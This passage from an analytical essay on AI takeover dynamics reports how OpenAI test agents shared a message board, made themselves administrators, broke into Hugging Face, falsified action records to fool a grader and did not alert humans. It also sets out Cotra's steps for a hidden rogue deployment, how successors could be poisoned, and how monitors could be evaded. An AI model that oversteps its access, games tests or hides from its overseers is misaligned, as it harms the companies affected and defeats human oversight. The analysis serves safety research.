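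A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument and explained it in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a project that starts with more ideas can find new ones faster and increase its lead in ideas without increasing its lead in time.

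The leading project's lead in time will shrink if most progress is public. Suppose it makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from published work that everyone can use. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind pushing both the leading car and the one behind it. As general progress speeds up, the follower needs less time to reach the leader's current position. He concluded that a decisive advantage is unlikely if progress is gradual and spread across many projects. But he thought one company would probably gain such an advantage if it did about 30% of the important research at the start of a period of rapid progress lasting several years.

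### What widens or narrows a lead

Secrecy keeps a project's discoveries from its rivals, but a project that sells nothing may run out of money or fall behind competitors that do sell. AI companies can partly avoid this tradeoff by using their best model for their own research while selling an older one. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's remark that a temporary lead in AI "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI.

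A known leader also attracts talented staff and investors, gets useful data from its customers, and can lobby for rules that make it harder for others to compete. These advantages resemble the conditions Arthur listed for increasing returns.

Leaks, spying and staff moving to competitors reduce the leader's advantage. Stealing a model's weights could erase a lead of many months in a day, although the thief would still need the hardware to run as many copies as the leader. Kokotajlo thinks theft did more to close gaps during the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades to steal from an entire economy. If AI research became ten times as fast but spying did not, more discoveries would stay secret long enough to be useful.

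### Three months ahead

Suppose two projects have equal hardware and fully automated research, and follow the same path three months apart. If software doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. Now suppose r is 1.2, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last.

| Months since the leader's first doubling began | Time the leader needs for its next doubling | Leader's software compared with the follower's |
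|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 1.5 times as good |
| 24 | 1.9 months | 2.6 times |
| 36 | 17 days | 15 times |
| 39 | about a week | about 160 times |

The lead never exceeds three months, but the leader's software advantage grows a hundredfold. Most of that growth comes in the last few months before the model breaks down, so the result depends heavily on r staying at 1.2. If r fell by 0.02 with each doubling, as in the earlier example, the advantage would peak at about 2.5 times. A rival with three times as much hardware could make up for that by running more copies.

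A 160-fold advantage would last only until the follower caught up, unless the leader stopped it first. Three months might be long enough to break into a rival's computers and sabotage its research, but probably not to build many factories and robots, which grow far more slowly than software.

However, the leader might not have to defeat its government in a war. Kokotajlo imagined a company using advanced technology to take over its government through lobbying, activism and some illegal methods. He usually also imagined that AI systems the company had built or bought had taken over the company first.

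## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: agents building on each other's gains

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took control of some of the company's research computers and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to pass a test, not to take over either company, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the test was graded. For days, they collected access, tools and information. They kept some of these footholds and lost others, and many agents used what other agents had already gained.

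METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, covers 7 to 13 July. It draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's report, 26 August. The technical report covers the period from the spring until after 19 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

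The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. An agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other.

### Notes in shared storage, May to July

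OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It meant to keep these agents apart from each other and gave most of them no internet access. But they all downloaded software from one internal service, Artifactory, where they could also leave files.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the shared storage asking other agents to upload it. Others began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the storage gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service. According to OpenAI, they relied partly on information from the board, which makes this the first clear case in the record of agents using what others had learned.

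On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves administrators of the service. They also created new administrator accounts that would remain after their runs ended, and they kept administrator control for more than a week.

OpenAI staff saw signs of this several times. One team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' heavy traffic eventually exposed them by crashing the service late on 4 July.

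The next day, OpenAI's security staff found the unauthorised accounts and took the service offline. They cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

### Why the clean-up of 5 July did not hold

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), about three hours after the first runs in METR's records began. They had a new message board by that afternoon, and at about 23:00 an agent started another, which most of them would end up using.

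The clean-up had closed the route the agents had used, but the same software had other flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The responders had also treated the episode as an ordinary security breach. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not understand the message board's significance, and that the rebuild erased it only as a side effect. They therefore had no reason to check whether agents could easily make another.

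The model itself was a further cause. Most of the agents were running on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of its training took place while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that this training had sometimes rewarded workarounds. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and during one of the runs that produced the model, agents probed their surroundings for weaknesses more and more often. Serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents also rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents think of a message board more readily in July, a tendency that deleting files could not remove.

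The clean-up resembles the test described earlier for telling a strong system from one that depends on its gains. If the agents had depended on stored notes and stolen accounts, removing them should have set the agents back. Instead, they did better the second time, reaching the internet about three hours after the first recorded runs began in July, compared with two weeks after the first note in May. This suggests that their success owed more to their own ability and to poor security than to the files OpenAI had deleted.

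The comparison is imperfect, though, because the agents in May were doing ordinary training tasks, while those in July were taking a hacking test. OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of them, some with enough budget to run for days. If training had strengthened the habit of looking for workarounds, the successes of earlier agents were still helping later ones, and the habit was also a foothold, although no agent had set out to gain it.

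### From a request for help to an attack by 700 agents

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed a grader would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool that grader. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

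About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its research in a file of notes. The second agent read them, thanked PHASEONE10841 and began assigning work to other agents. METR estimates that the second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the second agent.

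The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. This gave them freer internet access and later served as a base for the attack. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts that had already been exposed on the internet, and posted the credentials on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential data, including more credentials, from one of Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in.

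At about 16:00 on 11 July, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours, according to OpenAI, agents went from controlling one small part of one server to having administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). In all, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

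About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the grader. Most agents knew the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics, such as emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

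The agents joined within hours of arriving, without bargaining and usually without asking what they would get out of it, whereas Cortés had to win over each of his allies, and many left him when he seemed to be losing. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, which had learned in training to work with other agents. METR looked for free riding and did not notice any.

### What one agent learns, all can use

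A stolen server can support only a limited number of agents at once, and its owner can take it back. Agents can copy the knowledge of how to break into that kind of server with almost no effort, and any number of them can use it at once. If the agent that discovered the method wrote it down, it remains available after that agent stops running.

Agents that share their successes can be much more likely to complete a plan with many steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan has five steps, that each of 700 agents gets one try at every step, and that each try has a 1 in 200 chance of success. An agent working alone has about a three in a trillion chance of completing all five steps, and the chance that any of the 700 does so is about one in 460 million. If the agents share each success immediately, they need only one success per step among them. They then have a 97% chance of completing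 any single step and about an 86% chance of completing all five. With 100 agents sharing instead of 700, the chance of completing all five is about 1%.

In this example, the plan goes from hopeless to likely to succeed even though no agent gets better at any step. The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, which overstates the chance of success for copies of one model. If one copy overlooks a solution, the others may well overlook it too.

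Something similar happened when agents looked for a way to falsify parts of the record of their actions, hoping to fool the imagined grader. METR found that at least three agents had probably worked out a method on their own during 9 July, but hardly any others copied them. Later that day, another agent posted its version with ready-made code and instructions, and by midnight at least 30 agents had used it. Others improved it two days later, and METR found falsified entries in 96 records, all of them small tests. METR's reconstructed times may be slightly wrong, and it isn't sure why the earlier discoveries didn't spread. The most likely reason is that the first agents left nothing that others could easily use.

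Some agents also gave up their own chances so that the group could learn more. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't find out how the grader handles that answer. Agents that were nearly out of budget therefore volunteered to submit answers in ways that would send information back to the board after they stopped. The first attempts, on 9 July, revealed little. A coordinating agent read the reports and organised more attempts, which also failed. On 11 July, with help from a dozen or more others, one volunteer revealed part of the command that started the grader. Later agents used that result to plan more precise experiments.

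This is a fairly pure case of compounding, since each round of experiments started from what agents in earlier rounds had found, and most of those agents were no longer running. In the experiment with small models on household devices, notes for later copies had raised the success rate in much the same way, but the researchers had set up that chain of copies, whereas nobody set one up in the Hugging Face break-in.

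### A key left in storage, 13 to 19 July

By 13 July, the agents were losing their access to Hugging Face, and some turned back to OpenAI's systems. That morning they stole the key that the rebuilt Artifactory service used to certify its administrators, which gave them administrator access for the second time.

Six days later, during a test in a separate run, agents running on a different internal model found the encrypted stolen key in the shared storage, along with what they needed to decrypt and use it. They made themselves administrators again. OpenAI notes that they could keep this access without leaving a program running on the service, because they could issue themselves new credentials at any time.

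The second group only had to come across the files. It did not need to find the flaw the first group had used or contact any of that group's agents. This is stronger evidence for compounding than anything at Hugging Face, because the key was a gain that passed from one model to another, while each agent's success at Hugging Face might only have reflected how capable the shared model was.

This help might have made less difference than it appears. Agents had already become administrators twice without it, on 26 June and 13 July, and on 19 July other agents used a recently published flaw to take control of one of the machines that ran the service. So the agents that found the key might have got in some other way. But the agents of early July had needed more than five days of runs to become administrators of the rebuilt service, and saving that much work matters to agents with limited budgets.

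That day, agents gained full control of a cluster that supported OpenAI's research and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the company's central store. The secrets included credentials for the tool OpenAI used to monitor its own security. Agents that wanted to stay undetected might have tried to disable that tool.

METR noticed another case of inheritance but did not investigate it further. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice.

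A population of rogue agents that falls to zero can recover if the agents have left useful files behind and someone keeps starting new agents nearby. In the model of rogue copies described earlier, such a population cannot recover. Between 13 and 19 July, it did not matter whether any of the agents that had stolen the key were still running, because OpenAI was supplying new ones.

### Which steps needed the earlier ones

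Each stage of a break-in usually depends on access gained at the stage before, whether one agent does all the work or several hundred do. Judging how much the agents helped each other therefore also requires asking whether a single capable agent could have completed each step with enough time. The answers in the last column are judgments, because nobody has published an experiment that repeats the incident without a message board.

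| Step | Earlier gain it used | Could one agent have managed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet again, 8 July | None in storage, which OpenAI had wiped | Probably |
| Finding credentials for Hugging Face, 10 July | Internet access, and a request from another agent | Probably; one agent found them quickly |
| Obtaining confidential data, 11 July | Those credentials | Probably; the same agent did it |
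| Controlling several clusters, 11 to 12 July | Credentials and tools from the first servers | Perhaps, but more slowly |
| Learning how the grader started, 11 July | Failed experiments by earlier agents | No |
| Becoming administrators, 19 July | The key stolen on 13 July | Perhaps, through another flaw |

The most important breakthroughs at Hugging Face came from a few individual agents. Agents also made several discoveries more than once. On 8 July, one agent created a message board and another created a second without knowing about the first. On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of the inner layer of their sandboxes. These repeated discoveries suggest that the agents were capable enough to do without some of the help they received.

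A lone agent would have been slower and would have had no way to continue after its budget ran out. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the grader, which was their main goal.

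Hugging Face turned out to have little to do with that goal. One of the main coordinators assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the computers running the test, but there wasn't one. Each new credential made it easier to get further into Hugging Face but didn't help with passing the test. A campaign for real power could waste effort in the same way, since gains compound towards a goal only if they are useful for the later steps.

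The evidence also calls for caution because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. METR's team of three used it because the records were far too long for them to read in six days at OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved. METR caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was meant to assess, and could not rule out that it had lied. METR worried in particular that it had overstated how impressive the agents' teamwork was.

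The basic facts depend less on such judgments. METR identified the likely author or source of 99 out of 100 randomly drawn messages. The account of 19 July is less well supported because METR's inquiry stopped at 13 July. The best example of one model using another's gains therefore comes from OpenAI alone, and California has since sued the company over the incident. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a second loss of control over its own systems.

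### What limited the growth

The agents could accumulate access and knowledge, but they could not use these to create more agents. OpenAI started every run and gave it a fixed budget. The number of agents on the board rose when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and neither METR nor OpenAI describes an agent starting other agents. Rogue copies, by contrast, would use part of each gain to run more copies.

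Working at this scale also caused problems. One agent complained in a message that another agent's programs on Hugging Face's servers were blocking its own group's work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Agents developed rules for holding back and for vetoing each other's plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky proposal.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including JAN183411, the agent that had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. By early that morning, the eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped. METR does not know the cause, but thinks that some outside process ended the runs. This common-cause loss was much larger than any loss defenders had inflicted up to then.

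The mass ending of agents slowed the attack but did not stop it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 recorded actions for 11 July, 3,892 for 12 July and 1,130 for 13 July. The remaining agents still had the stolen credentials and used them to do some of the worst damage. On the evening of 11 July, agents had taken a key to Hugging Face's private network. Agents used it late on 12 July, about 21 hours after the mass ending, and then copied the company's source code. The agent that took the key may have been among the survivors. But losing nearly all the leaders would have hurt the attack more if the access had disappeared with them.

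Hugging Face removed that access on 13 July. It fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, along with many others as a precaution. It also got Modal to shut the agents out of the application they had been using as a base. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their keys no longer worked and decided to wait in case the service recovered.

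Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Its first attempt at this analysis failed because the safeguards on the commercial models it tried could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. The agents did not face this obstacle because OpenAI had turned off their usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

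The agents also made little effort to stay hidden from people. METR found that they often thought about getting past automated security checks but rarely about human investigators. Their traffic had crashed a service on 4 July, and unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials set off an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI says that the monitors it has since introduced, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Such monitors would be less reassuring if agents had a reason to deceive people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, expects that agents will soon be able to maintain a hidden foothold inside an AI company.

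The alarm on 19 July sounded at 12:03. One agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

This time the clean-up went much further. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They wiped the machines they knew to be compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely and removed Artifactory from the agents' environment, so they no longer had a shared service of that kind to break into. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved and locked away their weights. However, it found one more version still in use on 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

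On 5 July, OpenAI removed the agents' footholds but left the model, the test and the shared service in place. Two weeks later, it removed or rebuilt nearly everything the agents' successes had in common. This delayed OpenAI's own work, and at the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind while it tested its new safeguards.

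## A hidden foothold inside an AI company

OpenAI removed the agents' footholds in July because the agents had set off an alarm. Quieter agents might have kept theirs for much longer. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing.

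METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied. A METR researcher got around parts of it, but METR thought current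 models would find that very hard to do.

The companies could redact private information from what METR published, or leave the project without any announcement, so a fifth company with worse results might have dropped out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. It stands by its conclusions, and the main one does not flatter the companies that stayed.

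### Why starting is easier than lasting

Only one agent has to succeed for a rogue deployment to start, but the deployment then has to escape discovery every week. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.5% chance of starting one. If their chances are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. If the company then has a 5% chance of finding the deployment in any given week, the deployment has only a 26% chance of lasting six months. More agents would raise the chance that a deployment starts but not the chance that it lasts, and might make it less likely to last if failed attempts made the company suspicious.

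The weekly risk also depends on whether anyone is looking. In July, agents used their message board for days while nobody was searching for it. But on 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs less than six hours after the alarm.

Those agents were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched each of them with a task and a budget. In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that public evidence does not rule out a lasting hidden deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July. He doubted there was one, because the consequences would be obvious by now. That reason is weak if the agents are trying to hide. METR's Ajeya Cotra gave a better one when Patel interviewed her for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. She said the agents of 19 July seemed to have been very conspicuous as soon as they gained control of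 OpenAI's research cluster. Agents that planned to stay would probably have been more careful.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. No new report on the four companies appears to have come out by early December, but METR has published several reviews of Anthropic alone.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light,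 since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk "very low but not negligible" in its review of a report on an earlier Claude model. Anthropic's own rating has also risen, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A low rating that depends on what models can't do needs frequent checking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

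According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain situations. The company considers prevention only "somewhat likely" if a model were misaligned in all situations and nobody knew, which is the case that matters most for a hidden group. It also thinks such misalignment is very unlikely.

### Cotra's argument

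In her August 2026 essay on the Hugging Face attack, Cotra described how a small foothold inside an AI company could grow into a takeover. With the details she gave Patel, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agents start a hidden group inside the company, perhaps 100 to 10,000 strong, and keep it running on a small fraction of the company's computers.
2. The group draws in each new model the company trains, and so becomes more capable without having to do the research itself.
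3. With deeper access, it influences the training of later models to make them more loyal to the group.
4. These more capable members make the group harder to find and remove.
5. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company and the development of future systems.
6. Governments and armies come to depend on those systems, which lets the group seize physical power.

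Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating by AI agents known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test or looked up the answers. The 50% is her sense of how far agents have moved from such cases towards a takeover in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. It is not a probability or the share of steps completed, since as far as anyone knows the July agents never set up the hidden group that the first step requires.

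Cotra expects that leading agents will probably be *capable* of establishing a hidden, lasting rogue deployment by the end of February 2027, six months after her essay first appeared on 28 August. She clarified this two days after publication, after some readers took her to expect a takeover within six months. She gave no date for a takeover, and made clear that she meant one that begins with control of an AI company. In the interview, she said that agents might already be able to establish such a deployment, and that a dramatic improvement in security could prove her forecast wrong.

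### Does a new model join the old group?

The cooperation in July is the best evidence that a hidden foothold might make later steps easier. Most agents that found the message board joined the attack within hours, and agents running on a different model later used a key that the first group had stolen. According to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, the later agents also found the earlier discussions and finished one of the projects in them. The first group had tried to swap the programs it was supposed to attack for easier ones, but failed in the period METR studied.

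However, all of these agents were trying to pass a hacking test, so the later ones had an obvious use for a stolen key and a half-finished method of cheating. Their behaviour doesn't show that they would have helped a group with other aims. For example, a new model that Anthropic or OpenAI assigned to customer service would gain nothing from cheating on a hacking test.

Cotra answers that the group's aims could change. She imagines agents starting a hidden colony to help them cheat on impossible tasks. Without fixed budgets, the colony could evolve towards sustaining itself and making itself smarter with each new model. This is possible, but a group whose aims keep changing may also split, and it would have to persuade each new model to accept its latest aims.

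New models may also resemble old ones without any contact. A successor trained on similar tasks could learn the same habit of looking for workarounds and cooperate readily with older agents. Deleting the group would not remove the habit, as with OpenAI's clean-up of 5 July.

### Passing traits through training data

The third step would give the group more lasting influence, because a model it had helped to train might cooperate without being persuaded. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists a misaligned model trying to poison its successor among the risks that can arise long before a company releases anything.

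Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that traits can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them. They gave one model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out any that broke simple formatting rules. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. This raised the share of the time the copy named owls as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Harmful tendencies passed between models in a similar way.

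The effect generally disappeared when the two models had not started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start from the same weights and the first then changes slightly, a small enough training step on the first model's output can't move the second further from the first, and usually moves it closer, whatever the output is about.

A company often develops several models from one base, so a hidden group might influence the next few versions in this way, but a successor with a new base would break the connection. Simon Schrodi and colleagues also found, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), that the effect is fragile, since even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. In the owl experiment, the numbers made up all the extra training data, whereas a hidden group would probably control only a small part of a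 successor's training. Later stages of training could also undo the group's influence.

Data that openly teach a behaviour can influence any model, whatever its base model, but they are also easier to notice. The third step is therefore possible in principle, but the experiments are far from showing that a group could carry one goal through several generations of models.

### Work the company hands over

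In the fifth step, much of what helps the group comes from companies handing over work to AI because it makes them faster, which they would do even if no hidden group existed. As noted earlier, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers. If 10,000 of these were hidden agents, they would make up 0.05% of the total. They would be hard to notice, but they would also do little of the company's work, so they could control the company only by influencing the agents that did the rest.

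Those other agents would include the ones that check code, investigate incidents and guard the company's systems. If they did not join the group, handing more work to agents would give the company more defenders. Cotra's argument therefore depends heavily on new models joining the group, or on the group shaping their training.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far the handover has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much closer access to the data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help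 other AI developers, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

### Does time help the hidden group or the investigators?

Cotra thinks that much more time would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, while very fast and chaotic progress would favour the group. But the group could also use extra time to bring in new models and strengthen its position, and she doesn't think it would obviously be discovered if the process took twice as long.

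Her doubt makes sense if the risk of discovery falls over time. At a constant 5% a week, the group stays hidden for six months 26% of the time and for a year only 7% of the time. If the risk instead starts at 5% but drops by a tenth of its value each week, because the group keeps getting harder to find, it stays hidden for six months 62% of the time and for a year 60% of the time. Investigators who haven't found the group in the first six months would then have little chance of finding it in the next six.

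If the group becomes harder to find because of new models, a pause in training would help investigators, who could keep searching while the group stopped improving. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. She also warns that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so a pause may be of limited use until they know what to look for.

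Better access would make those weeks more productive. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that AI companies give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems and staff. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A hidden group would then have to deceive people who don't rely on the company's account of what its agents are doing.

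### A new model could expose the group

Every new model the group contacts might give it away. In July, the stolen key made a later step easier for agents that had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but by using it they accidentally exposed the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that their activity triggered the alarm that led OpenAI to discover it.

A new model could also report the group on purpose. None of the roughly 1,200 agents did so in July, although a few considered it. If they had decided independently, this would suggest that fewer than one in 400 agents would report such a group. But nearly all of them ran on the same model. Patel compared such a population to a single person, and on that view their silence is not much more informative than one agent's would be.

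Each new model with different training gives the company another chance to discover the group. If each had an independent 10% chance of exposing the group, the group would have only a 35% chance of staying hidden after ten new models. Cotra says companies now train new models every few weeks, so ten might arrive within a year. The group could avoid this risk by not contacting new models, but its ageing members would then be trying to hide from newer ones.

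Patel suggested that independently built models might be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra was sceptical of using open models for this because she expects them to be much less capable than the systems they would have to monitor. A company could still use several of its own models with different bases and training, so that a shared flaw would at least be less likely to keep all of them from reporting.

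### Poor security or a path to takeover?

Some critics think the July incident is better evidence about OpenAI's security than about AI takeover. Readers of Cotra's essay asked why the company had not run its tests on machines with no outside connections. One suggested that the agents had just tried very hard to complete a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, though he also describes two other cases in 2026 in which agents got out of their sandboxes.

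The critics are right that better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, and that the incident did not test most of Cotra's later steps. But agents whose only goal is to complete a task can still have a reason to start a hidden group if it helps them do so. The problem is also not limited to one company. Platformer reported that Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said no lab has a robust solution.

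The agents made very little effort to hide from people, which is a harder objection for Cotra to answer. She thinks this was because of what they happened to have read. She argues that if the research paper on their test had described human reviewers instead of an automated grader, they might have put the same effort into fooling humans. She adds that the models already understand people well enough to write poetry and give relationship advice. That is plausible, but deceiving a company's staff for months is a much longer task than anything the agents completed in July.

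Patel wondered whether a hacking test had primed the agents to hack. Cotra replied that an agent had also broken out of its sandbox during a biology task that was impossible because a tool was missing, so she thinks whether a task is impossible matters more than whether it involves hacking. Researchers could test this by repeating the July runs with impossible tasks from other fields, but they can't use the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI has shut it down.

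## AI 2027: a complete scenario checked step by step

In the last of Cotra's steps, a hidden group of AI agents seizes physical power because governments and armies have come to depend on AI. *AI 2027* describes how something like this might happen, at first almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025. The scenario has two endings, one in which humans stay in control and one in which AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

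Nick Bostrom told a well-known earlier version of this story in *Superintelligence* (2014), which divided an AI takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI system that still needs their help to improve. In the second, the system becomes better at AI research than they are and improves itself rapidly. In the third, it hides its aims and abilities while it gathers resources for a takeover. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly, and it may begin by killing humans with weapons it has already put in place.

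The takeover in *AI 2027* follows the same order as Bostrom's, but the third phase is different. Bostrom's system might get much of what it needs by hacking and deception. The AI systems in *AI 2027* mainly hide their aims, and people openly give them nearly everything else through votes, contracts and permits, so their gains can compound only while people keep agreeing.

### How the forecast has held up

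In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors had made the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. He acknowledged that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The exact sequence is very unlikely, like any long list of specific steps, but a takeover could happen by many similar routes.

Forecasts from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, have moved back and forth. When the scenario was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their medians were somewhat later. They have since tracked the automated coder, a milestone reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026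 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

A larger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used this to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that an AI system will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

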